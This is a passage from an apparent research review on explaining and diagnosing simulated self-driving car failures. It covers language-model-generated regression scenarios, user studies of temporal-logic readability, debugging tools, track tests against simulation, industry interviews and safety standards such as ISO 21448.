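A correct explanation should help predict which similar situations will cause the same failure. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses explanations this way to create regression tests, which engineers repeat after an update to see whether an old failure has returned.

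Cao and colleagues took their failures from DriveFuzz, a program that repeatedly alters driving scenarios. It tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Of 1,000 runs, 169 triggered the test oracle, which can label a run as a collision, a red-light violation, a lane invasion or a stuck car. When the researchers audited these failures by hand, their labels differed from DriveFuzz's record in 13 cases, and they marked 19 as uncertain. Up to 19 per cent of the failures therefore had doubtful labels. The researchers warn that a model may fit its explanation to the label if it lacks other evidence.

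They selected 30 of the failures, deliberately including more of the rare types, and processed each as follows:

1. A model reads the scenario, the label and the available measurements from just before the failure. It writes an explanation and states what is uncertain.
2. The program reduces the explanation to a pattern: the road users involved, how they interacted, the resulting failure and the conditions that a new scenario must keep.
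3. The model proposes changes to the weather, the route or the other road users that preserve those conditions.
4. An ordinary program builds the new scenario, rejects impossible ones and runs the rest in the simulator.
5. The researchers compare the video and other records with the pattern to decide whether the original cause survived.

In one of the original failures, the car collided with another road user in its path. A model given only a summary and the label "collision" produced a scenario in which the car ran a red light. The scenario based on the explanation reproduced the collision and the conflict that led to it.

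Six models each created two scenarios per failure, 360 in total. All were correctly formatted, but only 178 triggered the oracle. Another 143 left incomplete records that showed no failure, 20 failed to start properly or froze, and in 19 the car reached its destination safely.

Cao and colleagues reviewed the first scenario from each pair and compared these 180 scenarios with 180 that the same models created from only a summary and the label. A scenario was a *strict* success if the evidence clearly showed the original cause, and a *boundary* case if it kept only part of the pattern or lacked complete evidence. The table shows each model's successes out of 30.

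| Model | Strict, with pattern | Strict, without pattern | Strict or boundary, with pattern | Strict or boundary, without pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 11 | 10 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 10 | 19 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 9 | 20 | 15 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 13 |
| All models (of 180) | 65 | 53 | 99 | 80 |

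By the strict standard, the original cause survived in 36 per cent of scenarios with the pattern and 29 per cent without it, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.104). With boundary cases included, the figures were 55 and 44 per cent, and the difference was significant (p = 0.011). But that test treats the results as 180 independent pairs, although they come from only 30 original failures. If some failures are easier for every model, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

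A recurring failure did not reliably show that the original cause was still present. Of the 180 scenarios made with the pattern, 94 triggered the oracle, and at least 29 of those failures did not clearly have the original cause. Because only 94 scenarios failed, at least five of the 99 strict and boundary cases had no recorded failure, though they may have come close to one.

The pattern did not help when the original failure included a collision. By the strict count, eight of 72 scenarios succeeded with the pattern and 11 of 72 without it. Failures with several labels were also harder to reproduce. With the pattern, the models succeeded by the strict count in 45 of 72 attempts when the original had one label, but in only two of 36 when it had three.

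For nine of the original failures, no model achieved a strict success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then received the earlier results and reviews and tried again for up to four rounds. It created 132 more scenarios and recovered three of the nine failures, all in the first two of those rounds.

Two doctoral students took part in the reviews, but Cao and colleagues don't report how often they agreed. The cause here is an interaction on the road, not a fault in Autoware's code, and no one repaired the software to confirm it. Because a model helped write the pattern, a scenario could reproduce a wrong explanation and still count as a success.

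### Checks against persuasive mistakes

A fluent but wrong explanation may persuade an engineer to stop looking for the cause of a failure, whereas an engineer who receives 90 unexplained numbers knows that the cause is still unknown. Models can also settle on an explanation too early. Seegers and colleagues cite an analysis of 48,000 simulated diagnoses of cloud computing faults, in which settling on one theory and ignoring contrary evidence were among the strongest predictors of a wrong answer.

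As a safeguard, *AutonomyLens* (2026), a design for an automated testing system, has the language model cite particular times, events and signals in its explanations. The system presents these explanations as suggestions. An engineer can then check whether a cited event occurred. But the event may not have caused the failure, and an accurate citation can make a wrong explanation more convincing.

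Seegers and colleagues also require each analyst to list evidence against its own hypothesis or state that it found none. In one incident, the analyst assigned to the reporter's theory found the real fault while trying to disprove that theory. The ramp incident showed that withholding the theory from the other analysts kept it from misleading them. Giving it to one analyst was still useful, because in another incident only the analyst who saw the theory found an explanation that both engineers gave the highest mark.

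Agreement between analysts is useful but limited evidence for an explanation. More than one analyst contributed to the accepted explanation in eight of the nine incidents that had one. But the analysts all use the same model and start from the same timeline, so they can make the same mistake. The system's scores don't measure confidence. Across all 36 explanations, the rank correlation between the scores and the engineers' ratings was 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

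None of these four experiments tested a model's explanation by removing the suspected cause and rerunning the original failure. The methods of Wan and colleagues and of Feng and colleagues could provide that test when a simulator can replay the run. For the mining trucks, where only a recording is available, Seegers and colleagues suggest building simulated scenarios from each hypothesis and checking whether the results support it.

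## Studies of people who read the results

Researchers who develop ways to describe failures have mostly judged for themselves whether the descriptions are easy to understand. A few groups have tested formulas, simulated driving and debugging tools on other people. Most of these experiments used games, logic exercises or ordinary software instead of crashes found by a search.

### Judging what a formula allows

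Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 adults to read signal temporal logic (STL) formulas that restricted the moves of a team in a computer game. The game was capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants saw a starting position and a formula, and chose one of three answers:

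- The formula is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
- The formula is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- The formula is invalid, because a plan can satisfy it and still lose.

After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Participants earned a fixed $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the top scorers earned a bonus.

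On average, participants judged 45 per cent of the cases correctly. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33 per cent, and always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent, because half the formulas were valid. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If everyone had been equally good at the task, luck would have produced a standard deviation of only about 9 points, so some participants were clearly better than others.

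Siu and colleagues presented the formulas as symbols, indented English text and decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Participants who could read every word still had trouble working out what the rule allowed. Translating rules into English, as one program did with Lee and colleagues' aircraft rules, may therefore not be enough to make them understood. Longer formulas were not significantly harder than shorter ones, although all the formulas tested had between 17 and 49 symbols.

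Participants' answers were mostly right when a formula was valid and mostly wrong when it allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. One winning plan does not prove that a formula is valid, because a formula that allows even one losing plan is invalid. A safety assessor who made the same mistake would overlook the failures that a formula permits.

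Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such formulas. Familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28). These 13 participants were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to help a colleague judge whether an answer was correct.

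Siu and colleagues also checked whether researchers who claimed that temporal logic is easy for people to interpret had tested that claim. They searched the Web of Science, a database of scientific publications, for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that made the claim. Three cited relevant social science, but none used it to design their method. None of the 25 tested the claim on anyone other than its authors. The search used one query in one database, so it may have missed papers, but it suggests that such tests were rare.

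### Working through examples

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve readers' accuracy by having them work through examples. They recruited 55 people for a similar game, in which a blue player had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. Participants judged ten formulas of 43 to 97 symbols each and could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

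Two of the three groups had to draw paths before they answered. An answer of "valid" required three paths that satisfied the formula and won, and an answer of "invalid" required one path that satisfied the formula and lost. In one of these two groups, a program checked each path and rejected any that broke the formula. The third group, the control, drew no paths.

| Group | People | Gave up | Correct answers | Average time |
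|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 17 | 4 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% | 40 minutes |

The accuracy and time figures leave out the eight people who gave up. The table also omits four people who thought aloud during the task, because the researchers analysed them separately.

Drawing paths roughly doubled the time without significantly improving accuracy. However, the groups were small and individual scores varied so much that drawing paths with feedback could have changed accuracy by anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16. The overall accuracy of 65 per cent is also a smaller improvement on the earlier experiment than it seems, because guessing between two answers scores 50 per cent.

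The paths participants drew help to explain their errors. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths broke the formula they were meant to satisfy. But when a formula was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that satisfied it. A participant could draw three correct winning paths and conclude that the formula was safe without looking for a losing path.

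One participant avoided this mistake by imagining a robot that "was trying to get tagged". The participant was doing falsification mentally, by looking for the worst run that the formula allowed. Unlike Siu and colleagues, Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid formulas, so the bias towards "valid" may depend on the task.

### Misunderstandings of temporal logic

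In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied simpler tasks than judging every plan that a formula allows. They used linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL that measures time in steps instead of seconds. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas, and decided whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) added five surveys. Some covered sequences that end, as simulated runs do, whereas standard LTL describes sequences that go on forever. This difference can change what a formula means. For example, in a run that ends, "always, eventually, the car brakes" requires only that the car is braking at the last step.

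| Participants | Number | Errors in translating formulas into English | Errors in writing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| American logic students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers with LTL experience, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| American logic students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| American engineering students before a lecture on LTL, 2022 | 31 | 48% | 66% |
| British students after lectures, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
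| Researchers linked to a temporal logic symposium, 2023 | 24 | 20% | 34% |

The surveys used different questions, so small differences between groups mean little. But within every group, people made more errors when writing formulas than when reading them. A search algorithm generates the formulas that describe crashes, so the engineer only has to read them. People usually write the formulas for test oracles, and a mistake in one can make the program count the wrong runs as failures.

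One exercise asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one step. In the first study, four of the researchers' answers meant "at some point the light is on, and from the next step it stays off". A light that flashes five times before staying off also satisfies this formula. The researchers apparently assumed that "at some point" meant the first time the light came on.

Readers also applied formulas to steps they didn't cover. Some took "if the light is red, it is red three steps later" as a rule for the whole sequence, although without "always" in front it applies only to the first step. An engineer could misread Corso and Kochenderfer's turn-signal formula in the same way and conclude that a misleading signal at any time causes a crash.

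Students also misunderstood "until". In LTL, "red until blue" requires blue to come on eventually, but half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in 2022 thought it might never come on.

Replacing symbols with English words can introduce new mistakes. The students in the 2021 study used a version of LTL in which "after" means "in the next step". Some wrote it between two events, as they would in an English sentence. The software accepted these formulas, but they did not mean what the students intended. When the researchers renamed the operator "next_state", the results seemed to improve.

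### Whether the results apply to descriptions of crashes

An engineer who reads "the oncoming driver switches the turn signal in the first step" has an easier task than the capture-the-flag players, because the engineer needs to picture only one event and the simulator has already computed what usually follows. The formula is also shorter than any that Siu and colleagues used. The closest comparison is the task of translating formulas into English, in which people who had studied LTL made errors in roughly 15 to 40 per cent of their answers across the surveys.

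Other tasks involving formulas are more like the game. An assessor who approves an STL test oracle has to consider every run that the oracle would accept. To notice that one of Dynasto's rules can discard valid crashes, for example, a reader has to think of a crash that satisfies the rule but should be kept. Many players failed to find this kind of counterexample in the game.

Most participants in the game experiments were members of the public. Engineers who work on self-driving cars may do better, because they understand traffic and know their own software. But Siu and colleagues describe experiments in which Rick Vinter tested computer scientists trained in Z, another formal language. When a formula referred to real things, they tended to rely on what they knew about those things instead of the logic. An engineer might likewise read "signal" and assume that the driver then turns. In Vinter's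 experiments, years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

The experiments by Siu and colleagues are evidence against assuming that a description is clear because it is written in logic, or because an expert feels sure of its meaning. They did not measure an error rate for engineers reading descriptions of crashes, and Siu and colleagues do not claim that their figures predict how well people would check robots at work.

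### Example runs beside formulas

Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example runs alongside each formula and rearranging formulas into equivalent forms that are easier to follow. They also suggest asking readers which of several formulas is valid, so that "valid" is no longer the easy answer. They recommend testing such changes on people before claiming they work.

Hurley and colleagues' participants misled themselves with their own winning paths, so the choice of examples matters. Hurley and colleagues propose that a program choose the examples instead, picking a varied set of *edge cases*, which are runs that barely satisfy the formula. The program could find them with STL's robustness measure, which is close to zero for such runs. For the requirement that a car stay below 10 metres per second, it might show a run with a top speed of 9.9 metres per second.

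A formula that describes crashes should also come with examples of safe runs that satisfy it and crashes that don't. Most runs that satisfied Corso and Kochenderfer's formula for the fastest oncoming car ended safely. An engineer who saw one of the collisions beside a similar safe run could start looking for the difference between them. The engineer could also use a crash that doesn't satisfy the formula to see what else the formula leaves out.

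Examples can also help the people who write formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) gives STL formulas for the standard's critical highway scenarios. In early trials, most of the formulas were trivially true for some recordings, for instance when the vehicles were already dangerously close at the start. The researchers fixed this by requiring the situation to begin safely. Someone reading the original formulas without recordings could easily have overlooked the missing condition.

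Reimann and colleagues used their own program, *STL Debugger*, to develop and correct the formulas. Their experiments measured how well the finished formulas detected dangerous situations in driving data, but not whether the program helps other people understand a formula.

### Judging whether a simulated run is safe

Engineers and assessors also watch simulated runs and judge whether a failure matters. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024), Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues compared people's judgements with those of a common test oracle, which fails a car for leaving its lane. This oracle can miss obvious dangers. In one example, a car drove through a red light but passed the test because it stayed in its lane.

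The researchers recruited 50 people from companies, universities and the public. Participants watched runs in two simulators, BeamNG.tech and CARLA, on an ordinary screen and through a virtual reality headset. They rated the safety of each run from 1 to 5.

Participants gave significantly higher safety ratings to runs that passed the oracle than to runs that failed it. They also considered failed runs much less safe when there were obstacles on the road, although the oracle treats every departure from the lane the same way. One participant did not consider a run unsafe and noted that the car had left the road at the end without hitting anything. The oracle gives only a pass or a fail, so assessors need more information to judge how serious a failure is.

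The headset made no significant difference to the safety ratings. Participants felt safer when they could control the car's speed, but this result is hard to interpret. Changing the speed also changes the run, and the runs with speed control came last, when participants had more practice.

Participants also commented on how realistic the simulations seemed. Comments on the appearance of cars and scenery were mostly favourable (32 to 14), but comments on the placement and number of objects were more often critical (14 to 11). A crash can therefore look convincing even if the traffic around it is implausible, so an assessor should check the appearance and the traffic separately.

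The study used only a few test roads and did not require participants to explain what had gone wrong in the software. Its results are about whether a failure seems dangerous, not whether an engineer can diagnose it.

### Whether automated debugging helps programmers

The best evidence on diagnosis comes from ordinary software. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso gave 34 graduate students two programs to repair. One was Tetris, with about 2,400 lines of code, and the other was a less familiar program of about 4,400 lines that reads structured text files. The students worked with and without a tool that ranks lines of code by how likely they are to contain the fault.

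The tool helped the more experienced students find the fault faster in the easy task but gave them no benefit in the harder one, where Parnin and Orso had expected it to be most useful. Most students searched the list for lines that fitted their own ideas about the fault instead of reading it in order. According to *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?*, which discusses the experiment, only those who failed to repair the program worked through the list from the top. After several wrong suggestions, users lost confidence in the tool and stopped using it.

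Researchers often judge fault-localisation tools by how high they rank the faulty line. Parnin and Orso doubt the assumption behind this measure, that programmers will recognise a fault as soon as they see it. The same doubt applies to HINT's rankings of suspicious driving code.

In *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* (2016), Xia, Bao and colleagues objected that Parnin and Orso had tested students on only two faults in small programs. They gave 36 professional programmers 16 real faults from four larger projects. Programmers without a list of suspicious lines took an average of 26 minutes to find and repair a fault. Those with a list took an average of 11 minutes when the faulty lines were among its first five entries, and 16 minutes when they were in sixth to tenth place.

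These are large savings, but the researchers made the lists themselves, always placing the faulty lines near the top and filling the other places with random lines from the same run. The experiment therefore measured how much a reliable tool would help, but real tools sometimes leave out the fault. Xia and colleagues also excluded faults that seemed too easy or too difficult. The savings may not carry over to driving software, where a fault can affect several modules and the failure may not recur in every rerun.

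Instead of giving a ranked list, a tool can let programmers ask questions about what a program did. Parnin and Orso describe an earlier experiment with *Whyline*, which lets a programmer click on part of a program's display and ask questions such as "why is this rectangle blue?" It shows the code responsible, and the programmer can then ask further questions. In the experiment, 20 people worked on two real faults in a program of 150,000 lines, and those using Whyline were twice as fast as those using an ordinary debugger. An engineer investigating a driving failure could similarly ask why the car did not brake, and trace the answer back from one module to the next.

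### Tests with driving engineers

A brief review of the literature found no experiment that tested whether engineers of self-driving cars diagnose failures from search-based tests faster or more accurately when given formulas, groups or written explanations. The review was narrow and could have missed one.

The studies with practitioners described in earlier sections come closest to testing whether people can find an unknown fault, but no participant had to find one. The engineers and industry experts gave opinions on regions and rules, or compared explanations with a repair that already existed.

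Researchers could test readability directly by giving two groups of engineers the same failures, caused by faults the researchers had planted. One group would receive only the recordings, and the other would also receive the formulas or explanations. The researchers could then compare how long each group took and how often it found the right fault. Including some wrong explanations would show whether engineers notice the errors, which researchers cannot learn by asking them how readable the explanations are.

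## Track tests, industry studies and safety standards

An engineer can understand a simulated failure completely and still not know whether a real car would fail the same way. The most direct check is to repeat the failing case with a real car on a closed track.

### Simulated failures on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They used a Lincoln saloon running Apollo 3.5 and built a detailed copy of part of the site in the LGSVL simulator.

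In every case, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. The cases differ only in how long the pedestrian waits before starting (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). The requirement was □(d > 2.5 m), which means that the distance d between the centres of the car and the pedestrian must always be more than 2.5 metres. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so a violation in front of the car is a collision or very nearly one. Its side is 0.95 metres from its centre, so a violation beside the car may be less serious.

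The researchers simulated 1,294 cases, of which 2 per cent, or about 26, broke the requirement. Because each case had three numbers, they could plot the results and see one main cluster of failures. For the track tests, they chose two failing cases from this cluster, three safe cases close to failing ones, and two safe cases among other safe ones. They left out failures in which the pedestrian started late, because these were harder to reproduce with the track equipment. On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

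| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Track runs that broke the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to failing cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, among other safe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5 per cent of unsafe simulated cases were also unsafe on the track, but this figure is based on five of eight track runs, covering only two cases. Even if the eight runs were independent, the true share could be from about 24 to 91 per cent. One of the five unsafe runs broke the requirement by only 6 centimetres, while another ended with the car hitting the dummy. The simulation was still useful for choosing tests, since only one of the 15 track runs of cases that were safe in simulation broke the requirement.

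In that one run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian on the track, although it had stayed at least 5.85 metres away in simulation. That simulated distance was greater than the 5.45 metres in one of the two cases chosen as clearly safe. The warning sign was that similar cases had failed, which an engineer looking at this case alone could not have known.

The researchers also replayed the track recordings to see what Apollo had perceived, predicted and planned. In one run of the first failing case, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. In another run of that case, they blamed the planning module. For the second failing case, they blamed a wrong prediction once and planning twice. In the typical planning failure, Apollo kept switching between yielding to the dummy and overtaking it.

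So a single simulated failure can correspond to several different failures on the track. Fremont and colleagues call the causes they propose hypotheses, and they did not test them by correcting a module and repeating the run. They also do not report why the car failed in simulation. Their agreement rate measures only how often the outcome recurred on the track, so it cannot show how often a diagnosis made in simulation would be right.

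### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

Runs of the same case varied widely on the track. In one case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Fremont and colleagues give four possible reasons for differences between track and simulation:

- The car may start from a slightly different place because of errors in its satellite position.
- The car or the dummy may move differently, because the simulator's physics are incomplete or the dummy starts at the wrong moment.
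- The simulated sensors may produce different data, such as fewer points from the laser scanner.
- Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulator, which can change its timing.

The timing of the dummy's start was an obvious possible source of error, because a person triggered it by hand when a countdown ended. The dummy moved at 1 metre per second, so an error of half a second would put it half a metre out of place. The researchers therefore measured the dummy's actual movements in four track runs and simulated each run five times with the measured values.

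The researchers compared the car's paths using the *Skorokhod metric*, which measures the worst mismatch between two paths in both position and time. Two paths that differ by 1 metre at a single point have a distance of 1, as do two identical paths that are 1 second apart. The distance between the real path and its simulations averaged 5 to 11, compared with 1 to 4 among the simulations themselves. The difference remained even though they had corrected the dummy's timing. For example, the simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not fully account for a slight uphill slope. Simulations of the same run also differed from each other, which the researchers attribute to Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

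Track tests are too slow to check every failure. About eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for around 25 runs of 10 to 15 minutes each. Running all 26 or so failing cases four times would have taken 17 to 26 hours, excluding setup. A developer with hundreds of failures has to select a few for the track, and must first work out which failures are alike to choose sensibly.

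### Replacing parts of the simulation with reality

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) also found a measurable difference between virtual and physical tests. It claims to be the first work to quantify this difference, but Fremont and colleagues had already published measurements for their junction. Neither comparison separates the effect of the simulated sensors from that of the simulated movement.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) separated the two by replacing simulated parts of the test with real ones, one at a time.

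| Type of test | Sensor data | Movement of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Simulated | Real |
| Mixed reality | Real, with simulated objects added | Real |
| Real driving | Real | Real |

In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives on an empty track while its software receives images from the simulator. Cameras around the room measure the car's position, and the simulator moves its virtual car to match. In the mixed-reality test, the program inserts simulated obstacles into the real camera images. For the depth sensor, it compares the real and simulated distances at each pixel and keeps the shorter one, so a virtual obstacle hides whatever is behind it.

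The researchers ran hundreds of tests with a small model car on two indoor tracks. They used both modular software and an *end-to-end* system, in which neural networks turn camera images directly into driving commands. The software ran on the same workstation in all four types of test, which avoids the difference in computers in Fremont and colleagues' tests.

Differences in sensor data changed the car's behaviour more than differences in movement did, and mixed reality came closest to real driving. Failures often took different forms in different types of test. The tests used a model car avoiding obstacles indoors, without traffic or weather, so the relative effects of sensor data and movement may differ for a full-sized car on a wet road. Engineers still have reason to check a simulated perception failure against real sensor data before they retrain the network.

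### How a simulator error misleads an engineer

Suppose the simulated laser scanner returns too few points from distant pedestrians, so the perception module misses them. A search finds 50 crashes. A program describes the crashes with an accurate rule, such as "the pedestrian is more than 30 metres away when the car starts to turn", and clustering puts all the crashes in one group. When an engineer replaces the perception module's output with the pedestrians' correct positions, the crashes stop.

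All three results are correct for the simulator, and they agree because they share its error. The engineer retrains the perception network on simulated data, and the crashes disappear from the tests. But the real scanner had always returned enough points, so the retraining has not made the real car safer and may have made it worse at something else. An unexplained crash would have done less harm, because the engineer would not have known what to change.

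*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, calls such failures false alarms and warns that they direct engineers to the simulator's flaws instead of the car's. It adds that real failures found in simulation may only partly carry over to a physical car.

Using several simulators can expose some false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* calls a failure "valid" only if it occurs in all three of the simulators used, which is a different meaning of the word from the one used so far. A pedestrian who jumps in front of the car at the last moment will cause a crash in all three simulators, even though no car could have avoided it. The simulators can also share a flaw, such as drawing wet roads too cleanly.

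### What engineers say about search results

Little has been published about how companies sort their simulated failures. Interviews provide some information, but the researchers relied on what participants told them and did not observe the work.

For *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2023) interviewed 13 people from seven companies in Sweden during 2022. Most of them used *critical scenario* to mean one that could lead to harm. Few interviewees described using search algorithms to find such scenarios, although they were interested in doing so. Two engineers interviewed together were sure that a search would find many unsafe scenarios, but said these would not be very useful until somebody worked out what they meant and what the company could learn from them.

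The interviewees wanted to sort scenarios in three ways, and said they lacked good criteria for each:

- *Realism* is whether the scenario could physically happen. A sudden swerve may need more grip than the tyres have.
- *Relevance* is whether the scenario tests the function that the engineers are working on. One engineer said that very few of the scenarios tested concerned his team's perception system.
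- *Probability* is how often the scenario occurs in real traffic. Several people proposed estimating this from recorded driving and including it in the search, as adaptive stress testing does with p(x).

They did not agree on how strict the sorting should be. One product owner was more worried about having too few scenarios than too many. A software architect would keep scenarios that nobody has yet seen on the road, because traffic changes, as it did when electric scooters arrived. The two engineers who spoke about interpretation blamed unrealistic results on testers who set the limits of the search badly. At their company, they concentrate on critical scenarios only when the system is mature, because early software fails in ordinary traffic.

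One interviewee said that his company tests each software change largely by recreating recorded drives in simulation. This makes the tests realistic, but recordings can be hard to alter. In the 2026 review of research at a single car company, practitioners told Song and colleagues that many of their scenarios were still recordings that they could not fully search or modify. A company with such recordings cannot easily remove a road user and rerun the failure, so it cannot use most of the methods for confirming a cause.

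For that review, four practitioners at the company proposed 12 questions about testing, and five rated them for importance. The researchers then selected 17 papers on the two highest-rated questions and presented them to 21 practitioners. None of the 12 questions was about how to interpret a failure or find its cause, perhaps because the subject was testing and the company treats diagnosis as separate work.

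When the practitioners saw the papers, they found it difficult to interpret the scenarios from a method that uses reinforcement learning to make a car break several requirements. They also thought that a search for violations such as speeding might produce unrealistic situations. They were more positive about a method called CCTest, which uses braking distances and acceleration to calculate the hardest situations that a car could still handle. Any failure in one of these situations is valid by design, so nobody has to sort out unavoidable crashes afterwards.

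The two highest-rated questions, at 4.4 out of 5, were about end-to-end driving systems. The question of how to establish that a simulator is credible came next, at 4.2. If all five people rated every question, that difference equals one point from one person. The interest in end-to-end systems matters more for diagnosis than this gap does, because the methods of Wan and colleagues and of Feng and colleagues trace a failure through messages between perception, prediction and planning modules. A single network that turns images into steering has no such messages to compare or replace.

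For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from nine companies in six countries. The interviewees described building up evidence in stages, from testing software alone to testing complete vehicles. Faults are easier to isolate in the early stages, but hardware faults and delays appear only in the later ones. Two interviewees also described certification tests by outside bodies. A company that fails one may have to repeat or reschedule the test, so it needs a diagnosis quickly.

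These three studies cover a small part of the industry. The researchers in the international study recruited seven of its nine participants through their own contacts, and the Swedish study also began with people its researchers knew. Still, engineers in all three studies questioned how faithfully simulators represent real driving, and that agreement is informative.

### How much research covers debugging

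Shaw and colleagues wanted to find all research on debugging self-driving cars. They searched OpenAlex, a database of more than 250 million scholarly works, for papers that combined a term for self-driving cars with a term such as "diagnosis", "repair" or "root cause". The search returned 6,641 papers. The researchers screened the 2,000 the database ranked most relevant and kept 15.

The small number partly reflects their rules. They excluded:

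- papers published before January 2015 or after February 2025;
- papers in languages other than English;
- surveys and other reviews;
- papers about finding failures rather than acting on them;
- general research on explainable AI, unless it explained why a driving system had failed;
- papers mainly about communication between vehicles.

They also concentrated on modular software. The 15 papers include those by Arcaini, Wan, Feng, Sun and their colleagues, but not Corso and Kochenderfer's formulas or the methods for grouping misread images. The date limit rules out the 2026 experiments with language models. The count is fair evidence that there is little research on debugging compared with testing, but it doesn't include every method that can help someone understand a failure.

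Cutting the list at 2,000 results may have left out some relevant papers. As a check, Shaw and colleagues looked for ten relevant papers they already knew and found all ten among the first 1,300 results. This is reassuring, although they had taken their search terms from the same ten papers.

Of the 15 papers, two analyse collections of past bugs. Most of the other 13 try to locate a fault, and only three try to explain how the fault led to the failure. One manually analyses a self-driving race car's crash. Another explains a lane-changing program's decisions by calculating how much each input contributed to them. The third presents Sun and colleagues' method, which reads accident recordings.

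Minnerup and colleagues (2016) address how to reproduce a failure, which many of the other methods assume is possible. They save the complete internal state of the software at the moment it fails. An engineer can reload that state and step through the code line by line, without relying on a new simulation to reach the same point. This avoids the effects of a flaky simulator, but it requires access to the software and reproduces only the saved moments.

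Repairs can also be larger than a diagnosis suggests. Shaw and colleagues cite an earlier study of bugs in driving software, in which repairs changed 104 lines of code on average. A method that identifies one faulty line or setting may give the engineer a good place to start, but most of the repair remains to be done.

### What a safety assessor must be shown

An assessor has to judge more than whether individual faults have been repaired. ISO 21448, the standard that requires a numerical target for each hazard, covers dangers that arise when no part of the car has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to pick out a pedestrian in dark clothes. In the standard, a *triggering condition* is the circumstance that sets off the dangerous behaviour, here dark clothing against a dark background.

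One of the Swedish interviewees said that to prepare this kind of evidence, experts at his company list the known weaknesses of each function, the conditions that trigger them and the criteria for accepting the remaining risk. A validation engineer at another company said that a full analysis also covers the causal link between the condition and the hazard, and a measure of risk, probability or severity. A list of crashes does not directly provide any of this information.

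Other rules ask for related kinds of evidence:

- UL 4600, an American standard, requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe.
- UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, says that the system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A developer who wants to set aside a simulated crash under this rule has to show that it was unforeseeable or unavoidable.
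- EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of automated vehicles. As Song and colleagues described it in 2023, the car must cope with all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios, including ones that developers derive or extrapolate rather than observe. Developers must also have the credibility of their simulations assessed, which makes comparisons with a real car part of the evidence.

Coverage is the hardest of these demands to meet. ISO 34502 lists 24 critical highway scenarios that developers and assessors can both refer to. An assessor can ask which of the 24 the developer has tested and in which the car failed. But each scenario contains endless combinations of speeds and distances, and the list does not cover city junctions. Two of the Swedish interviewees said they prioritize scenarios covered by known standards, but that others still need testing. Another pointed out that ISO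 21448 gives examples of misuse but omits cases such as somebody hijacking the car.

Practitioners in the 2026 company review wanted to know how to argue that testing is complete, but the researchers found only one paper on this for end-to-end systems. Its method collects recorded examples of manoeuvres such as lane changes, learns how their speeds and distances vary together, and generates plausible variations of them. The practitioners considered the paper highly relevant, but could not say what level of coverage to aim for or how to measure it.

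### Turning one failure into evidence

The collision caused by a misleading turn signal in Corso and Kochenderfer's left-turn experiment shows how the different methods could contribute to a safety case.

The raw trajectory proves that the car can crash, and an engineer can replay it. But an assessor cannot tell from it whether the signal mattered, whether the car also crashes at other speeds, or whether the crash is likely enough to worry about.

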